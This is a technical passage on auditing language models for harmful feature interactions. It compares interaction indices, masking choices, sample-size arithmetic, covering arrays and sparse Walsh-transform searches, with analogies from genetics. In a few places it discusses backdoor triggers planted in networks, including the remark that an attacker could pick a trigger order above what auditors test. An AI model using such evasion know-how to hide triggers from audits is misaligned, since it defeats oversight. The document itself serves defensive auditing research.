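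None of these axioms guarantees that an index has the sign an auditor expects. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, 11 people can work on a task that needs at least two. Once at least two take part, each person adds 1 to the total, and each pair subtracts 0.1 through poor cooperation. Shapley-Taylor gives any pair an interaction of 0.1, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and Banzhaf gives −0.113.

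The indices disagree because a pair's local interaction depends on how many other people are working. It is 1.9 when nobody else is, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 when two or more are. The Shapley interaction index gives each of the ten background sizes equal weight, so it equals (1.9 − 1.1 − 8 × 0.1)/10 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives individuals a value of 0, because one person alone achieves nothing, so the 55 pairs share the total output of 5.5, or 0.1 each. Tsai and colleagues regard −0.1 as the sensible answer, and for large groups it is. But the 1.9 is just as real, and an auditor worried about two hostile sentences in an otherwise short prompt would want to know about it.

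Positive and negative local interactions can also cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among three features, which outputs 1 if at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair and −2 for the triple, a number they call non-intuitive. Any two features interact at +1 when the third is absent and at −1 when it is present. The pair's index is the average of these two values, and the triple's index is simply the change from +1 to −1.

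### What stands in for a missing word

The axioms take the outputs f(T) as given, but f(T) depends on how the auditor removes a feature. Tsai and colleagues delete the word. *ProxySPEX* replaces it with a placeholder token. Dhamdhere and colleagues set a word's embedding to zero in one experiment, and in another they replace a missing numerical feature with its average in the training data.

Deleting a word moves every later word to a new position and can leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Tsai and colleagues analyse a film review that contains the words "I have Never forgot this movie". In a model that predicts whether a review is positive, they report an interaction of 0.818 between "Never" and "forgot", although each word's own value is negative. Deleting "Never" reverses the sentence's meaning, so part of the interaction is a contrast with the opposite statement. The same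 problem would arise in a safety audit if deleting "not" turned a prohibition into an instruction.

A placeholder keeps the positions and leaves the meaning open, but a heavily masked prompt is still broken text.

The auditor can also resample by drawing replacements from some distribution and averaging the output over many draws. This keeps the inputs more natural but changes the size of the interaction. If a random replacement has the same effect as the original word 20% of the time, the four-way interaction in the conjunction falls from 1 to 0.8^4 ≈ 0.41, and some of the rest is assigned to smaller sets.

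*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes three ways to fill in missing features. A researcher can set them to fixed baseline values, draw them without regard to the features that remain, or draw them conditionally on those features. Conditional draws look the most realistic, but they can create interactions that the network doesn't have.

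For example, suppose two sentences always appear together or not at all, with equal probability, and the network ignores the second sentence, outputting 1 if the first is present and 0 if it isn't. With conditional draws, if the second sentence is known to be present, the first must be too. The average output is therefore 1/2 with neither sentence known and 1 with either or both known, which gives an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2. With a fixed baseline or unconditional draws, the interaction is 0. Conditional draws are suitable for measuring what the sentences reveal about the output, but not for finding out what the network uses.

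For a safety claim, the most relevant replacement is an edit a user or attacker could make, such as deleting a whole sentence or swapping in a harmless one of similar length. The auditor should repeat the measurement with a second kind of replacement. If the interaction changes sign, it may depend more on the replacement than on the original words.

### Methods that read weights or derivatives

Some methods avoid masking. In 2018 Tsang, Cheng and Liu introduced Neural Interaction Detection, which examines the weights between the input and the first hidden layer. Features can interact only if they reach a common hidden unit. For each unit, the method therefore scores a set of features by multiplying the smallest of their weights into that unit by an estimate of the unit's influence on the output. The score has no sign and doesn't refer to any particular input, and the effects of large weights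 can cancel in later layers. The method also suits language models poorly because they apply the same weights to every word, so the weights alone can't be used to tell which words in a prompt interact.

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee proposed in 2020, adds up second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input. It covers only pairs, so it too attributes larger interactions to pairs. Networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged) have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so the method needs a smoothed copy of the network. If a trigger has no effect until it reaches a threshold, the derivatives are large only near that threshold, and a coarsely sampled path may miss them. Most points on a path through embedding space also don't correspond to any text.

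### Do trained networks encode only a few interactions?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has based a long series of papers on the Möbius coefficient. The group argues that a well-trained network encodes only a few large Harsanyi interactions on any given input. If so, an auditor might be able to list them all.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, acknowledged that there was no solid guarantee that these interactions represented meaningful concepts. Their experiments found that the interactions were usually few and often transferred from one input to another. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, then proved a bound on their number under three conditions:

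1. Interactions above some order M are exactly zero.
2. The network's average confidence in the right answer rises as more of the input is visible.
3. Confidence does not collapse under masking. If the average gain over the fully masked input is u with m features visible, it must be at least (m′/m)^p · u with a smaller number m′ visible.

The bound on the number of interactions of a given order above a threshold τ grows roughly as n^(p+δ)/(τ·|η|), where δ is a correction and η is the share of interaction strength at that order that remains after positive and negative interactions cancel. In the experiments, p was about 0.9 to 1.5, so the bound grows far more slowly than 2^n unless η is tiny.

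Ren, Gao and colleagues tested this on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, using ten words from each sentence as features. They counted an interaction as large if it exceeded 5% of the largest one for that sentence.

| Model | Average number of large interactions, out of 1,024 | Average bound | Sentences meeting condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 | 90% |
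| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 | 85% |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 | 87% |

Sentences that broke the second condition had more large interactions, between 43 and 80 on average, but still a small fraction of the total.

This is good evidence that a short list can describe how these models respond to ten words in an ordinary sentence. It is much weaker evidence about high-order interactions in general, because the first condition assumes most of what an auditor would want to find out. (In the experiment they set M to 9, which ruled out only the single ten-way term.) Measurements of the three models support that condition, since their high-order interactions were usually close to zero. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that an interaction among 100 features would be an overfitted pattern that networks do not commonly learn. That may well be true of ordinary training, but an argument about what networks commonly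 learn does not rule out a deliberately planted trigger.

They also emphasise that the interactions reproduce the network's output on every masked input. But Möbius coefficients do this for any function, even a table of random numbers, so the result is informative only when a few terms are enough to reproduce the output.

Ren, Gao and colleagues list several cases in which the interactions are not sparse, including random noise, parity, periodic functions and OR relations. In an OR relation, any one of m features is enough, and this produces 2^m − 1 nonzero Möbius coefficients. A network that recognises sky from any of ten blue patches would therefore appear to have 1,023 interactions.

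### Shorter lists by construction

The group's later papers deal with the OR problem by splitting the output into two parts, one for AND interactions and one for OR interactions. Lou and colleagues use such a split in their study of next-word predictions. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. For each masked input T, the AND part is half the output plus an adjustable number γ(T), and the OR part is half the output minus γ(T). The method sets all the γ values to minimise the total absolute size of the interactions.

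An OR relation can then appear as one term, which is useful to an auditor when several features can each trigger the same behaviour. But the procedure has 1,024 adjustable numbers for ten features and sets them to make the list as sparse as possible, so a short list is partly a product of the method. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) named poor generalization as a weakness of earlier versions and developed one that looks for interactions shared by different networks. An appendix shows that their method gives sparser interactions than the original Harsanyi formula. The group has also used sparsity to choose the baseline values that replace masked features. An auditor who relies on the length of such a list should run the procedure on outputs shuffled among the masked inputs, to see how short a list it produces when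 there is no structure to find.

### High-order interactions and overfitting

To study how interactions change during training, Ren, Xu and colleagues in the same group trained several networks on images, text and three-dimensional shapes, typically with about ten features per image. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. Early training removed the medium-order and high-order interactions and strengthened the low-order ones. The networks then gradually acquired interactions of increasingly high order, starting around when the gap between training loss and test loss began to grow. The researchers interpret this second phase as overfitting.

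Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning removed many interactions within roughly the first 1,000 steps, and further training mostly added new ones. The removed and added interactions tended to be high-order, with positive and negative effects that largely cancelled. The surviving interactions were mostly low-order and favoured the target text.

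The theoretical bound on the number of interactions is inversely proportional to η, so it is weakest where positive and negative effects cancel. Zhang and colleagues find the most cancellation at high orders.

Zhang and colleagues' definition of noise is a bigger concern for auditors. They call an interaction generalizable if a second language model with a different architecture has the same interaction with the same sign. By this test, a backdoor planted in one model would count as noise, because the second model would not contain it. A high-order interaction that only one model has may be a harmless result of overfitting, but it is still part of what that model computes, so an auditor should examine it before discarding it.

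### Functional ANOVA and designed experiments

More recent work returns to statistical methods that predate neural networks. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) extends the Walsh description to features with any distribution, and each of its effects averages to zero over that distribution.

In *ORACLE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) apply this to networks that make predictions from tabular data. They divide each feature's range into bins, fit single and pairwise effects to the network's predictions by least squares, and then adjust the effects so that each averages to zero. A pair's interaction strength is the root mean square of its table of effects. Their method recovered known interactions better than several Shapley-based methods, both on synthetic data and on tables with a small or moderate number of features. The comparison favoured their method, because they also defined the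 correct answer as a functional-ANOVA quantity. They report that the approach works best when features have a natural grid structure, which text often lacks.

Auditors can see how much variance the fitted terms miss, because higher-order effects outside those terms go into a remainder. For the four-way conjunction with all combinations equally likely, single effects and pairs explain two-thirds of the variance, and the remaining third shows auditors that the list is incomplete. The formula that Kim and colleagues use assumes, in effect, that features vary independently. For the two sentences that always appear together, it would produce a false interaction, as conditional draws do.

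A designed experiment needs fewer model runs because it tests only selected combinations, but it can make some interactions impossible to tell apart. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studies five changes to how small language models are built, labelled G, M, S, E and H. The study trains models for only 16 of the 32 possible combinations, those with one, three or five changes switched on, and repeats each with two random seeds. If on is coded as +1 and off as −1, the product of all five variables is +1 in every chosen combination.

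This design separates single effects from pairs. But the product of all five is always +1, so the product of G and M always equals the product of S, E and H. The estimate for the pair G and M therefore includes the three-way interaction among S, E and H, and no analysis of those 16 combinations can separate the two interactions.

For an auditor, the five letters could stand for five sentences in a prompt. Suppose the output is 1 when S, E and H are all present and 0 otherwise, so G and M have no effect. Only two of the 16 chosen combinations give an output of 1, one with both G and M and one with neither. In both, the product of G and M is +1, so the estimated contrast for that pair is (2/16) × 2 = 1/4. The contrast for S and E is also 1/4. The auditor would therefore see an interaction between two irrelevant sentences as strong as the ones between the sentences that matter. The dummy axiom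 doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the index calculated from all 32 combinations, not to an estimate from half of them.

*Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) replaces a fixed list of combinations with randomly chosen combinations. The experimenter chooses a dose for each treatment, and the doses determine whether the experiment resembles a full or fractional design. For text, a dose would be the probability of keeping a word or sentence.

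### Matching the index to the claim

An auditor does not have to choose an index before running the model. A complete table of outputs yields all of them, and so do the Walsh coefficients if the auditor has them all. For the Shapley interaction index, the formula is

(−2)^|S| · sum, over every U that contains S and has |U| − |S| even, of w(U) / (|U| − |S| + 1)

In the four-way conjunction, every Walsh coefficient has size 1/16 and those of even order are positive, so a pair gets 4 × (1/16 + 1/48) = 1/3, as before. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025) uses the same idea for the Shapley values of single features. The method first approximates a network by a compact set of Walsh terms and then calculates the values exactly from those terms, so any error in the approximation carries over into the values.

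Calculating extra indices takes almost no extra work at that point, so it makes sense to calculate several and investigate the sets on which they give conflicting results. The claim should still determine which one the auditor reports.

| Audit claim | Index to report | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| These features together drove the output on this prompt | Local interaction with the rest of the prompt present | The result with a second kind of replacement |
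| These features have a joint effect when added to a bare prompt | Möbius coefficient (Harsanyi dividend) | The masked value |
| This list predicts the output across masked versions of the prompt | Banzhaf index for individual sets, Faith-Banzhaf for a capped list | Variance explained and the largest errors |
| This list divides up the change from the masked prompt to the full one | Faith-Shap or Shapley-Taylor | The values at a higher cap |
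| The interaction persists under both light and heavy masking | Shapley interaction index | The local interaction at several keep rates |
| The interaction matters across ordinary inputs | Functional-ANOVA term with resampled features | The sampling distribution and the unexplained remainder |
| Only single features and pairs matter | No second-order index is enough | Möbius coefficients of larger sets, and prediction errors on new combinations |
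| No dangerous interaction exists | None | The largest harmful local interaction found, and the chance that the search would have found a larger one |

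## Working out how many model runs are needed

With more than about 20 features, an auditor can test only a small fraction of the possible combinations. The number of runs needed depends much more on the order of the interaction than on the number of features in the prompt. Detecting that some combination causes harm also takes fewer runs than identifying which features are responsible.

### How errors grow with order

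Suppose each measured output has an independent error with standard deviation s. When we add or subtract outputs, the variances of their errors add up. A reference-based coefficient of order k combines 2^k outputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, so its variance is 2^k · s² and its error is

s · 2^(k/2)

A Walsh coefficient combines all 2^n outputs and divides the total by 2^n, so its error is s/2^(n/2) at every order. The background-averaged coefficient is 2^k times as large, and so is its error:

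s · 2^k / 2^(n/2)

The errors Poelwijk and colleagues report for the PSD95 protein match these formulas. The eight binding energies have errors of 0.03 to 0.14 kcal/mol, and the root mean square of these errors, 0.088 kcal/mol, serves as s.

| Order | Reference-based: formula | Reference-based: published | Background-averaged: formula | Background-averaged: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
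| 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The published reference-based errors vary within an order because each coefficient uses only some of the measurements, and some measurements were noisier than others.

Dupic and colleagues put the error of their fifth-order coefficients for the antibody CR9114 at about 0.005, which they get by dividing s by the square root of 2,048, the number of backgrounds. (Some copies of the article are missing the square-root sign.) This calculation treats each background as a single measurement, when each contributes an alternating sum of 32 measurements. The error is actually s/8, as in the earlier discussion of this dataset, or about 0.03. That is still too small to explain their largest coefficients.

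For sampled text, the number of answers needed grows even faster than the number of combinations. In the earlier example with rates near 50%, 100 answers per combination gave a pairwise interaction a standard error of 10 percentage points. Each added feature doubles the number of combinations and also doubles the answers needed per combination to keep that standard error. The total therefore quadruples with each added feature, from 400 answers for two features to 1,600 for three, 25,600 for five and 26 million for ten.

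A rare trigger is easier to measure than this suggests, because estimates of rates near zero vary much less than estimates of rates near 50%. Suppose the model gives harmful answers half the time when all ten features are present, and 0.1% of the time for each of the other 1,023 combinations. With 100 answers per combination, or 102,400 in all, the ten-way coefficient has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

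Even logits have some noise. If rounding differences randomly shift each logit by about 0.01, a ten-way reference-based coefficient has an error of 0.32, which an auditor could tolerate, but a 20-way coefficient has an error of 10.

### When there are more unknowns than runs

The number of possible interactions rises quickly with both the number of features and the order.

| Features | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of five |
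|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 8.25 trillion |

A regression needs at least as many runs as it has free terms. For 1,000 features, a regression with single effects and pairwise interactions has 500,501 terms, including the constant. With fewer runs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and the auditor needs a further assumption to choose among them, such as that most interactions are zero. Even with enough runs, as Poelwijk and colleagues point out, no regression can separate the effects of two mutations that always occur together in the data.

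Gaps in a nearly complete table affect the two forms of coefficient differently. The reference-based coefficient of a set uses only the outputs for its subsets. In a table of ten features, if the output for one pair is missing, the auditor can't compute exact coefficients for the 256 sets that contain the pair, but the other 768 are unaffected. Every Walsh coefficient uses every output, so the same gap affects all 1,024. If the auditor fills the gap with a guess that is wrong by d, each Walsh coefficient is off by d/1,024, while each of the 256 reference-based coefficients is off by d.

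Regression can also be used when some genotypes are missing. Park and colleagues removed half the genotypes from a simulated dataset and still estimated the averaged terms accurately, but this requires the missing genotypes to be a random selection. Dupic and colleagues add that when data are missing, the estimates depend on the highest order included in the model. The products of +1/−1 variables are no longer exactly uncorrelated in the sample, so leaving out a high-order term changes the estimates of the low-order terms.

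For this reason, even an auditor with noise-free logits gets errors when the table is incomplete. To estimate a Walsh coefficient from m random runs, the auditor can subtract the mean output, multiply each result by the product of σ values for the set, and average. The error is about

√((v + s²)/m)

where v is the variance of the output across masked prompts. The effects of all the other sets act as noise, even if s is zero. If the logit has a standard deviation of 2 across masked prompts, 10,000 runs give each Walsh coefficient an error of 0.02. The corresponding background-averaged coefficients have errors of 0.08 for a pair, 0.64 for five features and 20 for ten. Fitting the large low-order terms first reduces v, but the factor of 2^k remains.

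### How a fit underestimates extreme outputs

Geneticists often have far fewer measurements than terms to estimate. *Inferring fitness landscapes by regression produces biased estimates of epistasis* (Otwinowski and Plotkin, 2014) describes a study of HIV that measured about 70,000 of roughly 2^1800 possible genotypes. A pairwise model of 1,800 two-state sites has 1.6 million terms, or 23 for every measurement. The HIV researchers dealt with this by penalising large coefficients.

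Otwinowski and Plotkin tested what such a penalty does. They simulated 20 sites with only single and pairwise effects and fitted a model with the 211 terms it needed. With 250 genotypes, they needed no penalty and the fit was unbiased. With 200 or 150, the fitted model overestimated low values and underestimated high ones, and the bias was worse with 150. They conclude that the only way to avoid this bias entirely is to have at least as many independent observations as terms.

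Leaving out real high-order interactions causes a second bias, which more data does not remove. Otwinowski and Plotkin fitted the same 211 terms to 5,000 genotypes when half the variance came from three-way interactions. They show that the prediction error changes with the true value at a rate of 1 − R², where R² is the share of variance the model explains. So if a model explains half the variance, genotypes 10 units above the mean get predictions only about 5 units above it, on average.

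A high R² limits this shrinkage on average but not for every combination. The pairwise model of the earlier ten-feature trigger explained 99.1% of the variance but badly underestimated the full prompt.

The choice of sample can also hide the problem. When Otwinowski and Plotkin sampled genotypes from a simulated population after 100 generations of selection, the fits looked excellent, often better than fits to random genotypes, but predictions were badly biased for genotypes only one or two mutations away from the sample. An auditor who collects prompts by searching for harmful outputs could be misled in the same way, because the search also favours certain combinations of features.

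### Seeing a combination

An auditor can avoid estimating trillions of coefficients by asking only whether the runs include the dangerous combination. If random masking keeps each feature with probability 1/2, a given set of k features is fully present in an average of one input in 2^k. The chance that none of m inputs contains the full set is (1 − 2^(−k))^m, which falls to 5% after about 3 · 2^k runs.

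To see every set of k features, multiply this chance by the number of sets and choose m so that the result is at most 5%. This calculation (a union bound) is cautious, because it adds up the chances of missing different sets as if no two could happen together. For 1,000 features it gives these figures:

| Order | Number of sets | Runs to see one given set | Runs to see every set |
|---|---|---|---|
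| 2 | 499,500 | 11 | 57 |
| 3 | 166 million | 23 | 165 |
| 5 | 8.25 trillion | 95 | 1,030 |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 3,070 | 58,000 |
| 20 | 3.4 × 10^41 | 3.1 million | 103 million |

The numbers in the last column are small because each run includes many sets. An input with 500 features present contains 255 billion sets of five. Increasing the number of features from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only about 110 runs at order five, but moving from order five to order six more than doubles the total. A million runs would be enough to include every set of up to 13 features.

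Random masking is inefficient for finding a pure conjunction, a trigger that only needs all its features to be present. The full prompt contains all of them, so one run shows the behaviour unless something else in the prompt suppresses it. Half-masking, which keeps each feature with probability one half, is most useful for triggers that need some features present and others absent. A specific pattern of five present and five absent features occurs in one half-masked input in 1,024, and no other keep rate makes it more common. Seeing every on-off pattern of every set of ten features takes about 65,000 runs.

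If one extra feature suppresses a ten-feature conjunction, the best keep rate is 10/11. The auditor then needs 84 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, compared with about 6,100 at a keep rate of one half.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises the behaviour whenever the combination is present. If the model gives a harmful answer only 30% of the time and the auditor samples one answer per input, a given set of ten needs about 10,200 runs instead of 3,070.

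### Identifying the features responsible

If a prompt with 1,000 features still produces a harmful answer when half of them are masked, about 500 features could be responsible. If the cause is a conjunction and the output is reliable, the auditor can find its members by binary search. The auditor puts the 500 features in a list and masks the second half. If the answer is still harmful, every member is in the first half. If it isn't, at least one member was in the part just masked, so the auditor restores some of it. After about nine such steps, the auditor has the shortest opening stretch of the list that still causes harm, and its last feature must belong to the conjunction. The auditor keeps that feature on and repeats the search among the features before it. Each member takes about nine runs to find, so a conjunction of ten takes about 90.

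Identifying the conjunction takes more runs if the auditor has to choose all the inputs in advance. Each harmful input contains the whole conjunction, but it also contains each irrelevant feature with probability 1/2. With 15 harmful inputs, the chance that any of the 990 irrelevant features appears in all of them is about 3%. Collecting 15 harmful inputs takes about 15,000 runs, five times as many as are needed to see one.

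### Covering arrays from software testing

Software testers also have too many combinations of settings to try, so they use covering arrays to choose which to test. In a covering array of strength t, each possible combination of values for any t settings appears in at least one test.

With one of these arrays, an auditor can test all four on-off combinations of every pair among 1,000 features in only 14 runs. The auditor switches each feature on in seven of the first 13 runs, using a different set of seven for each feature. There are 1,716 such sets, enough for all 1,000 features. Any two sets of seven out of 13 must share a run, so both features are on together at least once. The sets differ but have the same size, so each feature is also on at least once while the other is off. In the 14th run, every feature is off, which covers the last combination.

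The auditor cannot use these 14 runs to identify the harmful pair. If each output is either harmful or harmless, 14 runs can produce at most 16,384 different sets of results, far fewer than the 499,500 pairs. *Our Research Program*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists fault localization, or finding the responsible combination, as a separate research area. *Locating arrays* are covering arrays with extra properties that help with this task, and *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) mentions their use for screening wireless networks.

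Moura, Raaphorst and Stevens (2019) note in *Upper bounds on the sizes of variable strength covering arrays* that the length of the best covering arrays grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (2016) analyses a practical construction that starts with an array missing a few combinations and then adds a row for each of them.

Moura and colleagues study arrays that give some groups of features stronger coverage than others, which suits an auditor who already suspects certain features. With 1,024 runs, the auditor can test every combination of ten suspicious sentences. If the auditor also includes or omits each of the other 990 sentences at random in those runs, they will almost certainly cover every four-way combination of all 1,000.

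Testers rely on covering arrays because most software failures involve few settings. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, one or two settings trigger most failures, and no known failure needs more than six. NIST therefore calls tests of all five-way or six-way combinations "pseudo exhaustive".

The argument depends on that record, and auditors have no equivalent for language models. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests deep learning systems under combined perturbations, describes the prevalence of low-order failures as an assumption of the approach. Someone who plants a trigger in a network can choose its order, and if they know the auditor tests combinations of up to six features, they could make the trigger depend on seven.

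The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the input into factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) discusses for models that answer questions about images. Suppose a tester has 12 versions of an image and 12 of a question, made by applying each of four types of change at three strengths. If the two factors are image version and question version, two-way coverage (testing every pair of values from different factors) takes 144 tests. If type and strength count as separate factors, there are four factors, and 16 tests can give two-way coverage while leaving 128 of the 144 combinations of image and question untested.

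Tests with high coverage do not necessarily find many faults. *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that activating more of a network's neurons during testing can fail to improve defect detection, so it evaluates a set of tests by the failures they expose.

### Parity and the cost of computation

If a model's output changes only when every feature in a set is present (a conjunction), the auditor mainly lacks data. Until a run includes the whole set, the outputs are the same whichever features belong to it, so more computing power won't help identify them. With parity, where the output depends only on whether an even or odd number of the relevant features is present, the auditor mainly lacks computing power instead. For example, the output might depend in this way on ten unknown features out of 1,000.

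Every random run is now informative, because a wrong set of ten predicts each output correctly only half the time. The probability that a given wrong set still fits after m runs is 2^(−m). After 83 runs, there is less than a 5% chance that any of the 2.6 × 10^23 wrong sets still fits.

Finding the right set is much harder than collecting those 83 runs. All averaged effects of one to nine features are zero, so the auditor cannot build the set from promising pairs or triples. A computer checking a billion ten-feature sets per second would need about eight million years to check them all.

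If the outputs are exact, the auditor can use algebra instead. Each run shows whether the number of present features that belong to the set is even or odd, which gives one equation. Slightly more than 1,000 random runs give enough equations to work out which of the 1,000 features are in the set, and an ordinary computer can solve them quickly. But the method fails if one output in ten is wrong, because the equations then contradict one another. About 300 runs would still contain enough information to identify the set, but the auditor would need a way to search for it.

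An auditor who can choose the inputs does not need to search. Switching a single feature reverses the output if that feature belongs to the set and does nothing otherwise. Running one starting prompt and then switching each of the 1,000 features separately therefore identifies all ten members in 1,001 runs. If one output in ten is wrong, repeating this from 40 random starting prompts and taking a majority vote for each feature is enough and takes about 40,000 runs.

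A language model is unlikely to compute the parity of ten sentences, but an auditor who reads that a method needs only a few hundred runs should also ask how its computing time grows with the order of the interaction. Changing one feature at a time works so well for parity because each feature in the set affects the output whatever the values of the others, whereas a feature in a ten-feature conjunction affects it in only one of the 512 combinations of the other nine.

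### What genome-wide searches found

Geneticists who search for interactions in human populations can study only the combinations of variants that people happen to carry. In most studies, they look at single-letter differences in DNA, known as SNPs.

Murk and DeWan (2016), in *Exhaustive Genome-Wide Search for SNP-SNP Interactions Across 10 Human Diseases*, tested every pair among about 300,000 SNPs in 45,171 people. That makes 45 billion pairs for each disease. With the usual 5% threshold, more than two billion pairs would pass by chance even if no interactions existed. They therefore required a P value below 10^(−12), about 0.05 divided by the number of pairs.

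To pass that threshold, an interaction has to be about 7.1 standard errors from zero instead of 2. Having an 80% chance of detecting it then requires about eight times as many people as a single test would. For the 8.25 trillion sets of five among 1,000 features, the same correction requires 7.8 standard errors and nine to ten times as much data as a single test. The number of tests is therefore a smaller problem for an auditor than how errors grow with the order of the interaction.

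*Two-Stage Two-Locus Models in Genome-Wide Association* also found, in simulations, that about 1,500 people were enough to detect pairs of SNPs that explained 5% of a trait's variance, even after correcting for multiple tests. Two shortcuts that screened SNPs before testing pairs detected fewer interactions than testing all pairs. An auditor who keeps only the features with visible single effects can miss interactions in the same way.

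Most real interactions in human traits have been much weaker than that. Ferreira, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*, explain that most SNPs have small effects, so the interactions between them are probably smaller still. Interactions are also harder to detect than single effects of the same size. *Identifying gene-environment interactions across genome-wide, twin, and polygenic risk score approaches* calculates that detecting them takes more than twice as many observations. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a single effect has only about a 15% chance of detecting an equally large interaction between a gene and the environment. The drop is so steep because the genome-wide threshold is about 5.5 standard errors, and doubling the variance of the estimate lowers the expected result from about 6.3 standard errors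 to 4.4.

Ferreira and colleagues reduced the number of tests by testing each variant for interaction with one score that adds up the effects of many others. In data on 97 traits from about 344,000 people, they found 144 such interactions. When they looked for the individual variants responsible, they identified 38 pairs.

*A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals* (Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a variant's effect depends on the rest of the genome taken together. This resembles estimating how much a feature's effect varies across random backgrounds. In simulations with 291,273 people, the test had at least a 90% chance of detecting interactions that explained 0.5% of a trait's variance. Across 53 real traits, it found 16 significant cases. An auditor could use this kind of test to decide which features to study further, but a positive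 result does not identify the other features involved.

Neither study was a search for high-order interactions. In *Considerations in the search for epistasis*, Balvert, Cooper-Knock and colleagues (2024) report that exhaustive methods often stop at four-way interactions, and the few that go further can handle only a limited number of SNPs at once. They also write that searches for epistasis have largely failed to account for "missing heritability", the part of inherited variation that single SNP effects do not explain.

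Data on human populations contain very few examples of any given high-order combination. Murk and DeWan included only SNPs whose rarer version makes up at least 15% of copies in the population. If the rarer version makes up exactly 15%, about 28% of people carry at least one copy. If ten such variants are independent, about one person in 370,000 carries all ten, so a study of 45,171 people would probably include nobody who does. An auditor can put all ten features into one prompt and run it as many times as needed.

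## Searching when there are too many interactions to list

If only a few interactions are large, an auditor can find them without estimating all the others. Identifying one set among n features takes about n yes-or-no answers, one for each feature. Finding K sets should therefore take roughly K × n measurements instead of 2^n. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) gives a method that takes a number of measurements proportional to K · log2(N/K), where N = 2^n is the number of feature combinations. With 20 features and 100 large Walsh coefficients, that expression is about 1,300, while the complete table requires 1,048,576 runs.

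### Finding four terms among 1,024

Suppose a network has ten features and its output is

f = 4 + 3σ_2 + σ_7 + 2σ_4σ_6σ_9

where σ_i is +1 when feature i is off and −1 when it is on. The auditor doesn't know this formula and wants to find the four nonzero Walsh coefficients.

The auditor first divides the features into two blocks, 1–5 and 6–10, and switches each block on or off as a whole, which takes four runs. The output is 10 with both blocks off, 0 with only the first on, 8 with only the second on, and −2 with both on. The auditor then applies the Walsh transform to these four outputs, treating each block as one feature, and gets four sums of coefficients. Each of the 1,024 coefficients is included in one of these sums, depending on whether its set has an even or odd number of features in each block.

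| Members in 1–5 | Members in 6–10 | Sum | Nonzero terms inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | (10 + 0 + 8 − 2)/4 = 4 | constant |
| odd | even | (10 − 0 + 8 + 2)/4 = 5 | {2} and {4, 6, 9} |
| even | odd | (10 + 0 − 8 + 2)/4 = 1 | {7} |
| odd | odd | (10 − 0 − 8 − 2)/4 = 0 | none |

The auditor can't see the last column yet, and fills it in by repeating the four runs ten times, reversing the state of one feature each time. Reversing a feature changes the sign of every coefficient whose set contains it. The sum of 1 becomes −1 when feature 7 is reversed and otherwise stays the same, so it contains only the coefficient for {7}. The sum of 5 becomes −1 when feature 2 is reversed and 1 when feature 4, 6 or 9 is reversed. A single coefficient could only switch between 5 and −5, so this sum must contain more than one.

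To separate them, the auditor repeats the procedure with the odd-numbered features as one block and the even-numbered features as the other. Now {2} is the only set in its sum, so the auditor can read off its coefficient, 3. Subtracting 3 from the earlier sum of 5 leaves 2. After the same subtraction in the reversed runs, this remainder changes sign only for features 4, 6 and 9, so the last set is {4, 6, 9}. Subtracting this set's contribution as well leaves nothing unexplained.

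The two rounds take 88 runs, but they share 22, so 66 are enough. The search found {4, 6, 9} even though none of these features has any average effect alone or in a pair. An auditor who began with single effects and built larger sets from them would have missed it.

### From ten features to a thousand

In real networks the other coefficients are small but nonzero, and they add noise to every sum. Large coefficients are also not scattered at random among the possible sets, although the 2013 method assumes they are. *SPRIGHT* (2015) analyses a search with three groupings of the features. If the search always correctly identifies the sums that hold a single coefficient, about 0.41 × K sums per grouping are enough to recover K coefficients with high probability. Kang and colleagues built SPEX from this kind of algorithm, but report that the original version failed on every problem they tried.

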